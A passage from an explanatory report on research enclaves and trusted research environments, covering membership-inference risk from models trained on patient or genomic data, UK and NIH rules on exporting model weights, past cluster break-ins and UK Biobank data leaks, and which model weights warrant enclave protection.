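3. He runs the record through the released model. If its confidence looks more like that of the models that trained on the record, he concludes that the person was in the data.

The harm from revealing that someone's record was in a model's training data depends on the dataset. If a hospital trained the model only on patients from its HIV clinic, being in the data reveals the person's diagnosis. Being in UK Biobank, which recruited volunteers from the general population, reveals much less.

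It is easy to misjudge how well such an attack works. Suppose a model is trained on the records of 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents. An attack that finds 60 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else would flag 600 members and 9,900 other people, so fewer than 6 per cent of those flagged would be members. A stricter attack might find 5 per cent of the members and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag 50 members and 99 other people, so about a third of those flagged would be members.

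The cautious attack finds far fewer people but is a greater threat to those it finds. A reviewer should therefore ask how many members an attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few non-members. An average score across the whole dataset can hide a serious leak about a few unusual patients.

### Testing the model or changing the training

Since staff cannot check a model by reading its weights, they can attack it themselves before releasing it. SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit from British researchers, automates membership inference and related attacks. A successful attack is a good reason to keep the model inside, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is safe to release, because someone may later invent a better attack and the TRE cannot recall a released model.

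Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The training program limits how much each person's record can change the model and adds random noise to hide what influence remains. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible models, the training must satisfy:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

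Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting better. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. The guarantee also limits membership inference. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can find at most about 0.27 per cent of members, which is 0.1 per cent multiplied by e (about 2.7). In the town, it would find at most about three people instead of 50.

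The noise makes the model less accurate, often especially for small groups such as people with rare diseases. The guarantee also depends on how the model was trained, so a reviewer cannot verify it from the finished file alone. She would have to inspect the training code and confirm that it produced this file, or run the training herself. Either is feasible for a person, unlike reading 70 billion weights.

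### What TREs allow

Some TREs don't let models out at all because they have concluded that they cannot yet judge the risk. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British population studies, lets approved researchers bring AI models in but not take any out "under any circumstances". The reason given in its December 2025 policy is that participants' data may be embedded in the weights. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to test a model on outside data or use it in a clinic.

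Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also forbids exporting trained models, and the organisation will not approve projects that aim to build one for export. Researchers can train a model inside and take out its performance statistics, and any outputs that pass the ordinary checks. Genomics England is reviewing the policy.

The Data Portal of Dementias Platform UK, another TRE, is more flexible. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025), in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, describe a framework developed in workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public. Staff assess a model's risks before considering its release. The evidence for the framework is early feedback from the people involved, which suggests that it is workable but does not show whether it would catch a model that leaks data.

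Dementias Platform UK has also developed two alternatives to releasing a model. It can host the model inside the TRE, so that others can use it without getting the file. It can also support federated learning, in which a model trains at several sites while each site's data stay where they are. Someone still has to check the model that federated learning produces.

Hosting looks like the better option for most medical models. It prevents anyone from copying the weights, and the operator can withdraw the model if a new attack appears. But Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT through ordinary queries, without access to its weights. A TRE that hosts a model must therefore still control who can query it, limit the number of queries and check the answers.

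A policy of refusing exports also depends on the staff who apply it. According to the University of Dundee's assessment, one dedicated person is not enough for information governance, especially with new technologies such as AI.

### NIH's pause on generative models

American universities that use dbGaP genomes usually keep their own copies, so no TRE checks what researchers take out. NIH instead controls models through the agreement that researchers sign to get the data. Its 2025 notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081) classes generative models trained on controlled-access data, including their parameters, as "data derivatives". The agreement therefore restricts the parameters as well as the genomes.

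If the doctoral student trains a generative model on dbGaP genomes, the notice affects her in several ways:

- NIH must have approved this use of the data.
- She may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, so she cannot publish the weights with her paper.
- When the project closes, she must delete the model along with the data. She may ask to renew the project to keep using it.
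- She may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

The notice is not entirely clear on whether researchers may train generative models. One sentence lists training such a model, along with sharing or keeping one, as something that may disclose data and "thus" violates the agreement, but a later paragraph allows approved users to continue training models. Researchers can reasonably follow the later paragraph because it is more specific.

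The notice covers only generative models, including those with strong differential privacy. Membership inference also works on classifiers, so a model that predicts disease from a genome might reveal who took part in a study without being covered by the notice.

One objection to the policy is that the type of model is a poor measure of how much it reveals. Another is that other scientists cannot check a published result if the original team had to delete the model. They could ask NIH for access to the same genomes and retrain the model, but this could be very expensive for a large model. The original team can avoid deletion by renewing a finished project just to keep the weights, but this creates paperwork for both the team and NIH.

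Responses to NIH's broader draft policy on controlled data raise similar concerns. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. It also argued that the risk of identifying someone depends on context, what other data people can link, and their analytical tools, which rules based only on the type of data don't account for.

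NIH's caution is still defensible. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, and participants cannot change their genomes, which also reveal things about their relatives. A delay of a year or two frustrates researchers but does no permanent harm to the people who gave their data.

NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause. In May 2025 it asked for comments on how generative models leak data, which privacy techniques work and what other safeguards might help. The deadline was 16 July 2025, and NIH's *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments* now includes the responses. NIH also promised guidance, but in August 2026 the notice still listed no successor, so the pause appeared to be in force almost a year and a half after it began.

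NIH already has some experience with a compromise, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. On the server NIH cites as an example, researchers upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. The researchers benefit from the controlled genomes in the panel without getting a copy of them.

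NIH does not currently let researchers build such panels or servers. In the December 2025 draft, it asked whether approved users should be allowed to operate them if they protect the panel against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and have NIH or another federal agency fund or run the server. Similar terms for generative models would let researchers keep a model in use after a project ends without giving anyone the weights.

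## What the record shows about whether enclaves protect data

A university that calls its enclave secure may mean that the enclave complies with a standard, that it can resist an attack, or that its users keep the data inside. One of these can be true without the others. For example, UK Biobank lost data through its researchers' accounts without anyone breaking into its platform.

The evidence for all three claims is thin. No known study compares enclaves with ordinary clusters that hold similar data, and institutions may not notice a breach or may keep quiet about it. Even a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose 20 enclaves each run for five years, or 100 enclave-years in total, without a known breach. If the true rate were 3 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would still be about one in 20:

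e^(−0.03 × 100) ≈ 0.05

If operators notice only half of all breaches, a true rate of 6 per cent a year would fit the record equally well. At that rate, an enclave would have about a one-in-four chance of a breach within five years.

### The break-ins of May 2020

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), by the University of Bath's incident commander, gives an unusually detailed account of the attack that closed supercomputers across Europe. The attack spread through SSH, the encrypted connection that researchers use to log in to clusters.

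Many researchers log in with a pair of SSH keys instead of a password. The public key is stored on the cluster, and the private key stays on the machine they connect from. The private key should have a passphrase, but the software accepts an empty one and the cluster's administrators cannot check. Researchers tend to have accounts on several clusters and copy data between them, so one cluster may hold private keys to others. SSH also keeps a list of the machines each user has visited, so an intruder who takes over an account can find both the next target and the key to it. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes a European security team's description of an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

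The attack reached Germany first and probably entered Britain through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that ARCHER's operators cancelled all existing passwords and SSH keys, and that five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg became unavailable. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reports that the Jülich research centre shut down three systems and Dresden's technical university shut down one. Silicon UK also lists a cluster in Barcelona, the Leibniz computing centre in Bavaria and CSCS in Switzerland.

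Bath received its first warning late on 11 May. Davenport authorised blocking outgoing connections the next evening, and on 13 May staff concluded that intruders had compromised the cluster, Balena, and took it offline. A message circulated among British centres identified a file called `.fonts`, which gave the intruders root access, and another file that probably altered the logs. Bath's staff did not know which flaw the intruders had exploited, so they could not be sure they had fixed it when they reopened Balena on 22 May. According to Davenport, people without access to classified information still did not know which flaw it was six years later.

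The European security team thought the intruders wanted processor time to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage. He found no evidence either way about whether they took anything from Balena, and an intruder who can alter logs may leave none. Bath had barred sensitive data from Balena, which probably limited the harm more than anything staff did after the warning.

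Some enclave controls would have slowed this attack. CITADEL requires a second login factor and an approved network address, so a stolen key would not be enough to get in. ARCHER's operators chose a weaker remedy by requiring a password as well as an SSH key with a passphrase. An intruder who controlled the user's computer could record both. Once an intruder had root, an enclave that relied only on file permissions would have protected data no better than Balena did. None of these accounts mentions an attack on an enclave, so these are inferences from how enclaves work.

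### Later attacks, and a test without results

In February 2021 the security company ESET described Kobalos, a backdoor it had found on academic clusters and elsewhere. On most of the infected machines, the intruders had replaced the SSH program with a version that recorded users' passwords. ESET could not determine what the intruders wanted and saw no sign of cryptocurrency mining. It recommended two-factor login, which would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

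In 2024 another security company, Oligo, reported that intruders had spent at least seven months breaking into clusters that ran Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray's developers expected operators to keep it on a private network, so its job interface did not require a password. Some operators had exposed it to the internet, giving the intruders access to their AI models and stored credentials. Lincoln Laboratory's user-based firewall guards against the same mistake on a compute node, but many clusters have nothing comparable.

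Neither company named its victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had an enclave. Public reports of break-ins at enclaves are rare, but there are few enclaves, and universities have little reason to publicize break-ins.

Operators could fill part of this gap by hiring testers to attack their systems and publishing the results, but Oak Ridge gave no results when it announced CITADEL's red-team test. According to OLCF, Kevin Kerr, the security official who approved the system after months of evaluation, had also advised its designers on what could go wrong. Seeking his advice was sensible, but it makes his approval less independent than the outside accreditation.

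The announcement would be much stronger evidence if it stated whether the testers started with an ordinary account or with root, how long they had, and what staff fixed afterwards. The test also took place before Frontier opened. SURF's penetration test in the Netherlands has a similar limit, since a pass shows only that the system withstood the attacks the testers tried that day.

### False Claims Act settlements

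The best-known evidence of compliance failures comes from lawsuits. The False Claims Act lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims over 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. The Justice Department alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university had not implemented some of the required controls, had misrepresented when it would implement them, and had used a cloud provider that did not meet the Defense Department's security requirements. A former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, who had made the accusations, received $250,000.

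Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a case brought by two former members of the university's security team. The case concerned a laboratory that did cyber-defence research for the Pentagon. According to the Justice Department, the lab failed to install, update or run anti-virus tools until December 2021 and had no system security plan until at least February 2020. The university had also reported a security score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus, although it had no campus-wide system to which the score could apply. The department called the environment behind the score "fictitious".

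Both universities settled before a court had decided whether the accusations were true. The Justice Department's announcements did not allege that anyone had stolen data, and Georgia Tech said in 2024 that there had been no breach. The cases are therefore poor evidence that weak compliance leads to lost data, but better evidence that the score a university gives itself can be badly wrong for years and that it may take an employee to expose the error.

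Two settlements cannot show how common such errors are. CASC reports that more than half of its member institutions responded to NIH's new terms by upgrading an environment they had built for patient records and attesting themselves that it complied. Most of those attestations may be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

### UK Biobank before and after its platform

UK Biobank allows a rough before-and-after comparison because it first sent researchers copies of its data and later moved access to an online platform. Between 2012 and mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects received copies. The researchers promised to keep the data secure and to delete them when their projects ended, usually after three years.

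Some of those copies became public. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in March 2026 that staff had first found participants' data in an online code repository in 2022. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and a few had accidentally uploaded data with it. UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal notices to have such files taken down. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a summary of a Guardian investigation.

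The Guardian also found one volunteer's record by matching it with medical details she had supplied. Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had chosen to share those details. He is right that a stranger would find it harder to identify someone this way, but a relative or employer may already know when someone had an operation.

UK Biobank's oversight committee links the repository leaks mainly to downloaded copies of the data, and many copies remain. Around 1,500 institutions could download data before the change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. About 200 have exemptions that let them keep copies.

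The repository problem seems unlikely to resolve itself once researchers have no local data to upload, although the committee expects it to. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that scripts written for the platform may have run on participants' data. A computational notebook, for example, can save a table of results directly below the code that produced it, so a researcher who exports the notebook may also export patient records. Since 30 April 2026, researchers have had to run a checking tool before they post code on GitHub, the largest repository.

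By contrast, UK Biobank believes that the sellers' data in the April 2026 sale listings came from the platform. Its staff first looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download free, and only three appeared to offer participants' records.

Staff traced those three by comparing the participant identifiers in samples and screenshots with the identifiers UK Biobank had supplied to each project. This method can show which project received a record but not, by itself, whether someone took the record from the platform or from an older download, so UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals' own accounts.

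| Exposure | What became available | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories, from 2022 | Parts of many datasets, one covering more than 400,000 people | Mainly downloaded copies, though code from the platform could also carry data |
| Listing linked to Second Xiangya Hospital | Records offered for all 500,000 participants | The platform, according to the lead researcher, but the project also held older downloads |
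| Listing linked to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital | A screenshot from that hospital's project, and a dataset supplied to a different project in Shanghai | UK Biobank believes the platform, but has not explained how the two came together |
| Listing linked to Tongji Hospital | An extract with some health outcomes | The platform, according to the lead researcher |
| MUMDATA, a Chinese training company | A screenshot in course materials, and a sample that staff could not link to a project | Unknown |

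On this evidence, the platform reduced the risk of accidental leaks but did little to prevent deliberate ones. New projects no longer receive a copy of the data that they could lose or upload by mistake, but a dishonest user could still disguise records as results. Comparing the number of incidents before and after 2024 would not show how much safer the platform is, because old downloads are still in circulation, UK Biobank now searches for leaks every day, and journals ask for code more often than they used to.

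The platform's provider looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Its alerts had already led UK Biobank to introduce multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful but does little to stop a registered researcher from lending a colleague the account and reading out the login code.

### Delay and workarounds

Researchers may also break the rules, such as by sharing accounts or keeping forbidden copies of data, because an enclave slows them down. No published survey appears to measure how often this happens, and people who do it have good reason not to admit it, so the available evidence is indirect.

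Borrowed accounts are the most obvious workaround in the UK Biobank case, and lead researchers blamed two of the listings on them. In both, the borrower wanted to sell data, but the registered colleague may have lent the password just to save someone the trouble of registering. UK Biobank does not know the sellers' motives, so the case cannot show how many researchers share accounts for convenience.

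Scientists who need unusual software can also ask for an official exemption from the rules. When UK Biobank moved to the platform, medical imaging researchers objected that it lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created its exemptions. Granting exemptions was more honest than leaving researchers to break the rules in secret, but it kept more copies of the data outside the platform. Purdue made a smaller concession when it dropped the second approval for exports because approvers were hard to find.

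The Georgia Tech case is harder to defend. According to the government's complaint, the university let a laboratory go without anti-virus software to satisfy the professor who ran it. A senior researcher who brings in grants may find it easier to get a rule waived than to follow it.

Complaints are a poor measure of delay. UK Biobank had notified more than 28,000 researchers, but they sent only 97 messages about the incident in the two weeks after it closed its platform and stopped the jobs running on it. The rest may have been unhappy but stayed silent because they knew why the platform was closed and a complaint would not have reopened it.

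A useful survey would ask researchers anonymously whether they have used a colleague's account, photographed a screen or chosen an easier dataset to avoid an enclave. Choosing an easier dataset breaks no rule, but it is still a drawback of enclaves. If an enclave drives away half of its users, it will have fewer leaks even though its data is no better protected.

### Paperwork and outside assessment

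In an August 2026 submission to the Defense Department, EDUCAUSE complained that compliance paperwork often costs more than the security itself. According to Cummings, this paperwork includes security plans, plans of action, overlapping policies and constant preparation for audits. EDUCAUSE argued that if the department required less of it, universities could spend the savings on reducing actual risks. Some requirements are written for institutions that run their own machines, so a university that rents cloud services has to document settings that only the provider can see.

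The argument is plausible, especially for universities with few security staff, but published figures give it mixed support. CASC cites a survey by COGR, an association of research universities:

| Annual research spending | IT costs | Preparation and training |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $12,500 | $7,400 |
| Larger institutions | About $147,000 | $65,555 |

In both groups, IT cost more than preparation and training. These categories don't exactly match the ones EDUCAUSE meant, because IT staff also write documentation and training can improve security. An outside assessment, at the federal estimate of $117,768 for a larger institution, would bring the total for preparation, training and assessment to about $183,000, which is more than the IT costs. However, a certificate lasts three years, so the university would not pay for an assessment every year.

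EDUCAUSE also has an interest in the outcome, since its members pay for compliance. Its strongest point may be that institutions can put work into documents that don't describe anything real. Georgia Tech's alleged score of 98 is an extreme example, but it also supports outside assessment, because an assessor who asked to see the campus-wide system would have discovered that there wasn't one.

Outside scrutiny might have helped UK Biobank too. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, the privacy campaign group medConfidential pointed out that the platform seemed to have no output checking. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) added that nobody had independently assessed whether the platform satisfied the Five Safes. UK Biobank already knew outputs weren't being checked, having agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until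 they were. It still let researchers export results from the data already there.

An independent assessor could have put pressure on UK Biobank to act sooner. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* now requires assurance from external experts before the platform reopens, along with approval from the bodies that supply health records. Researchers' institutions must also confirm that they have deleted the data from finished projects. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by 22 October a security company had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, but the government and health data bodies had not yet approved it. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

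CASC values a written outside audit as a way to communicate the state of a system, but audits have limits. An assessor using NIST SP 800-171 has no reason to fail an enclave for leaving its outputs unchecked, and no checklist would have identified the then-unknown flaw that gave intruders root access in 2020.

A cheaper and more revealing test would be to give someone an ordinary researcher's account and a set of invented patient records, and ask them to get the records out of the system. On UK Biobank's old platform, the tester could have renamed a table of records as results and downloaded it. The operator would have learned about the weakness without leaking anyone's data, and could have repeated the test after each change to the system.

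## Which model weights and datasets call for an enclave

Most AI models on an academic cluster are public downloads. If the doctoral student needs a language model, she usually downloads the weights from a site such as Hugging Face. Anyone else can download the same file, so storing her copy in an enclave would not keep it secret. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The student still needs to know that nobody has tampered with the file, which she can check by comparing its fingerprint with the one the developer published.

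An enclave makes sense only for files that somebody has a reason to withhold. The table sorts those files by the reason.

| File | Who restricts it | By what instrument | Does a current rule call for an enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's unreleased weights, lent for research or testing | The company | Loan or hosting agreement | No, unless the agreement does |
| Weights with hazardous abilities | Usually the developer | Its own release policy | No |
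| Weights made under a defence contract | The US government | Contract clause, and sometimes the ITAR | In practice yes, if the weights are CUI |
| Weights trained on controlled data | The data's supplier | Data-use agreement or a TRE's rules | Often |
| Licensed text | The publisher or library | Licence | No, unless the licence does |
| Hazardous biological data | Usually the laboratory that produced them | Its own policy or a funder's terms; export rules for some unpublished work | Rarely |
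| Unpublished test questions | The test's authors | Confidentiality agreement, or simply not publishing | No |

The rules that require an enclave for model weights are therefore mostly the older ones on government information and research data. If no rule covers a model, its owner decides whether to keep it in an enclave, even if the model is valuable or dangerous.

### Why somebody would withhold weights

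Researchers can test most commercial models by sending them questions over the internet, so the weights never leave the company. Some research requires direct access to the weights. For example, to find out which internal calculations lead a model to a false answer, a researcher has to read the numbers that pass between its layers, which a company's public service does not normally supply. The company can either run the researcher's code on its own machines or lend the researcher the weights. Like a data-use agreement, a loan agreement can specify who may use the weights, on which nodes, and when they must be deleted.

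A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither law requires a university to build an enclave, but a company that lends out its weights has good reason to pass its obligations on to the borrower.

Models with hazardous abilities are harder to deal with because a university may have developed them itself, leaving no outside owner to insist on protection. A model trained on viral genomes might help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. The developers of Evo 2, a large model of DNA released in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and then published the weights. They could instead have included those genomes and kept the weights in an enclave open only to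 approved researchers. The model would have been more useful to virologists, but people would also have had a reason to steal the weights.

Under a defence contract, weights can be controlled even if the training data are public. Suppose a university trains a model on public photographs to recognise military vehicles from a drone. If the contract makes the weights CUI, the university must protect them under NIST SP 800-171, just as it would protect a technical drawing. If the project is fundamental research that the team is free to publish, the weights normally stay open. If the government classifies the weights, a research enclave is not enough and they must be kept on a classified network.

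Weights trained on controlled data usually start out in an enclave because the data are already there. The data supplier then decides whether the weights may leave. Several British trusted research environments (TREs) don't allow it, and NIH restricts generative models trained on its controlled-access genomic data.

### Text, viruses and exam questions

A publisher may license a newspaper archive to a university for use only by its staff and students. A project folder with strict permissions can satisfy such a licence, so an enclave is often unnecessary. Some suppliers require stricter controls. The HathiTrust Research Center, which provides access to millions of scanned library books, lets researchers analyse copyrighted volumes in a locked virtual machine and reviews the results before releasing them. This is effectively an enclave, although the books contain no patient records or state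 secrets.

The genomes of many dangerous viruses have been in public databases for years, and an enclave cannot make them secret again. Unpublished experimental results are more sensitive, especially those that show which mutations help a virus spread or escape a vaccine. US rules on dangerous pathogens mainly govern the physical material. Export controls can cover unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens, but they may not cover a table of mutations, so the laboratory will usually have to decide for itself whether to keep such a table in an enclave.

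Test questions need to stay secret because future models may train on them if they appear online, and a high score will then no longer show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems. The set may be only a few megabytes, which makes it easy to leak, and a leak can't be undone. An enclave is particularly useful when a company doesn't want testers to copy its weights and the testers don't want the company to see their questions. A third party could run the model on the questions in an enclave and release only the scores, much as SURF acted as the go-between for DNA and government records.

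### An export rule that nobody enforced

For a time, US export law had a category for model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025, requiring licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the new category, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The *AI Diffusion Rule* also applied to some weights produced outside the United States.

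A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-sixteenth of the threshold, which few universities could have reached. Isambard-AI, which has a peak speed of 21 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, would have needed at least 55 days with every GPU at full speed, and real training is much slower. The rule would have mattered to academic clusters mainly when a company lent them a model.

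The rule also had wide exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that open weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. The most advanced American weights could be stored abroad only under strict security conditions, which were the closest the rule came to requiring an enclave.

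On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision, concluded that the rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally rescinded it. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

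The formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The government had never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rescission also removes category 4E091. As of December 2026, the EAR therefore have no category specifically for model weights.

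The new rule instead restricts access to computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed places. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.

### A restriction by letter

The government can still restrict a particular model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic then needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit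 unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

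The legal basis for the first letter was disputed. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat an AI model itself, and remote access to it, as subject to export control. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Neither of the department's grounds depended on category 4E091, so the November rescission left both in place, and another developer could receive a similar letter.

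Such a letter would also affect a university that had borrowed the model, because the company could no longer let the university's foreign students use it without a licence. If the model were in an enclave that already records its members' citizenship for ITAR work, staff could remove those students the same day. On an open cluster, staff would first have to find out who was using the file and what citizenship they held. This is a practical reason to put borrowed weights in an enclave, although the letter did not require one.

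The dispute over remote access also affects enclaves that host a model for outside users. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the department had long held that letting a foreign person use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the person could not download it or receive controlled technology. On that view, a collaborator in Canada could send questions to a model in the enclave but might need a licence to receive a copy. The June letter contradicted that view, and the November rule narrowed it for data centres, so an enclave's operator cannot rely on it.

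### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three main American nuclear weapons laboratories. It opened in April 2024 and did its first year of research outside the classified network. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on the machine. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Los Alamos announced at the same time that Venado would move to a classified network.

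Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August the move was complete and Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model. The public could already use o3 through OpenAI's services, but OpenAI had not released its weights. People working on a classified network cannot send questions to a company's public website, so the model has to run on machines inside that network.

The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network for national security research, apparently not to protect OpenAI's weights. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) quotes associate director Mark Chadwick as saying the plan had "always been to move it to the secure network". Venado therefore shows that a company will let its unreleased weights run on a government supercomputer under tight security, but it does not show what level of security the company would demand from a university.

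Other laboratories have avoided having to protect a company's weights. In July 2025 Anthropic extended its hosted Claude service to Lawrence Livermore's staff of about 10,000 and kept the weights itself. Argonne National Laboratory runs language models for researchers on its own machines, but many of these are models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. A laboratory needs to protect a company's weights only if it wants a closed model and cannot use the company's servers.

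### Isambard-AI's two kinds of user

Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GPUs, has to serve both open research and the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), a government body that tests advanced models. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the conflict between these uses from the machine's builders' point of view. Academics should be able to log in easily with their university accounts, but the institute's work requires the operators to meet government standards for access control and cybersecurity, including a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre.

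The British government classifies its information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. As a national research resource, Isambard-AI handles only Official material. If the government classified a model's weights as Secret, the institute would have to run the model elsewhere.

The Bristol team tightened access for everyone instead of reserving a secure machine for the institute. Users authenticate with a second factor and receive a short-lived login certificate. Administrators connect by a separate route, and no single account has root on every system. An outside company monitors the logs around the clock, and staff can cut off a suspicious user without shutting down the cluster. Users get access through projects, as they do in an enclave. Each project has a lead researcher, a start and end date, and a list of users, according to Williams and Alam in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*.

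These measures would have made the attacks of May 2020 much harder, since a stolen certificate soon becomes useless. They do less to separate two authorized users from each other. Alam and colleagues explain that virtual machines, the usual solution, are hard to adopt because AI researchers want the full speed of the hardware. To address this, Bristol has since tested a sandbox for the institute's users, with its own separation on the interconnect.

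The institute can do much of its work without putting secret weights on Isambard-AI, because a company can let it test an unreleased model remotely. The institute's own experiments may be more sensitive. For instance, testers might train a public model further on hazardous material to find out how dangerous the model could become, and the resulting weights would be dangerous even though the original model was public.

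### A public model trained on restricted data

Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning, and it is one of the most common uses of AI on academic clusters. If the doctoral student downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on restricted data, the resulting file may reveal something about that data, even though the original file was unrestricted.

She may be able to keep the two apart. A popular method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If one layer of the model is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, it has about 67 million weights. An adapter for that layer could consist of two thin grids, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192:

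2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, or about 0.4 per cent of the layer

At that ratio, the adapter for the whole 140-gigabyte model would take up about 550 megabytes. The cluster could keep one copy of the original model in a shared read-only folder, and only the adapter and the training data would need an enclave. The student must still run the combined model inside the enclave, since its answers could reveal the training data.

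Merging the adapter into the model would not hide it. Anyone with the merged file could download the original model and subtract its weights from the merged ones, recovering the combined effect of the adapter's two thin grids, apart from small rounding errors. The merged file therefore needs the same protection as the adapter, even though almost all of the information in it is public.

Whether a rule requires that protection depends on what the student used for fine-tuning:

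- **Genomes from dbGaP.** NIH's pause applies only if the result is a generative model.
- **Hospital notes.** HIPAA has no separate category for model weights. If the model can reproduce a patient's notes, the hospital should treat the file as a patient record, and it would be wise to do so until someone has tested the model.
- **An ITAR-controlled drawing.** A model that can reproduce the drawing's technical details probably counts as technical data itself, so the restrictions on the drawing would apply to the model too.
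- **A licensed newspaper archive.** The licence decides. An older one may not mention AI training at all, so the university would have to ask the publisher.
- **The laboratory's own unpublished virus experiments.** A funder may require a review of research that could be misused, but no general American rule sends the weights to an enclave.

The virus model could do far more harm than the newspaper model, but its protection may depend entirely on the laboratory that made it. Before the first training run, the laboratory would have to decide whether to use an enclave, because every checkpoint saved on open storage is another copy to find and delete.

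## Does the case for keeping model weights in enclaves hold?

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights in an enclave uses a design that universities developed for patient records and defence data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall a stolen copy, so it makes sense to keep the weights where few people have access and little data can leave.

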